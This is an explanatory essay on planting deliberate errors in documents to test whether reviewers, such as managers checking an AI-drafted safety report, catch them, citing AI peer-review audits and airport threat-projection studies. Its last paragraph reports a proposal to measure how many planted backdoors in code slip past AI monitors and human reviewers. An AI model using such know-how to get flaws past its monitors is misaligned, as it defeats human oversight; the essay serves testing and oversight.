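A joint score can also be uninformative. In *The Role of Feedback in Cognitive Offloading during Human-Computer Collaboration*, by Trierweiler, Wiese and Wahn, 26 people tracked moving objects on a screen and could delegate any of them to a computer partner that they knew never made mistakes. They saw the team's score after each round, but they did not delegate more than the 26 people in an earlier study who saw no score. Both groups scored about 5.8 out of a possible 6, so they had little to learn from the feedback.

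### Planting errors that work

Planted errors have to be hard enough to separate good reviewers from poor ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) inserted 100 errors into psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models caught nearly all of them, so the researchers created harder ones by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The company could likewise delete a hazard from the safety report and see which managers notice.

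*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) offers a more complete design. AI systems reviewed one clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with up to four errors each. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The clean copy revealed false alarms, and having few errors per copy kept the papers realistic. A company could test its managers the same way, giving each copy to a different person so that nobody could find the errors by comparing versions.

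The planted errors must also look natural. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners considered about a third of the fake threats at one airport unrealistic. In a document, a different font or a recent edit could reveal that an error was planted. The company could reuse mistakes that its AI system has made, then occasionally ask managers to guess which errors were planted. If they guess better than chance, their scores are probably too high.

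Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only the threats that the software inserts may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no fake. They recommend regular covert tests with real objects to remind screeners that a threat could be genuine. Similarly, if every safety report contained exactly one planted error, a manager could stop reading once she found it, so the company should vary the number and sometimes plant none.

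The most serious danger is that a planted error reaches the regulator. At the airport, the fake weapon exists only on the screen, but a false figure in a report stays until somebody removes it. The company should therefore plant errors only in a review copy, keep a list of them, and release the report from the clean original after adding the managers' corrections of real errors. It also has to stop anyone else from using the review copy, because an engineer who relied on a false safety limit in it could cause the kind of accident the report is supposed to prevent.

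Planting flaws as tests is more dangerous in software, where a flaw could give an attacker a way in. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI companies use controlled tests to measure how many planted flaws, such as a backdoor in code, get past both their AI monitors and human reviewers.
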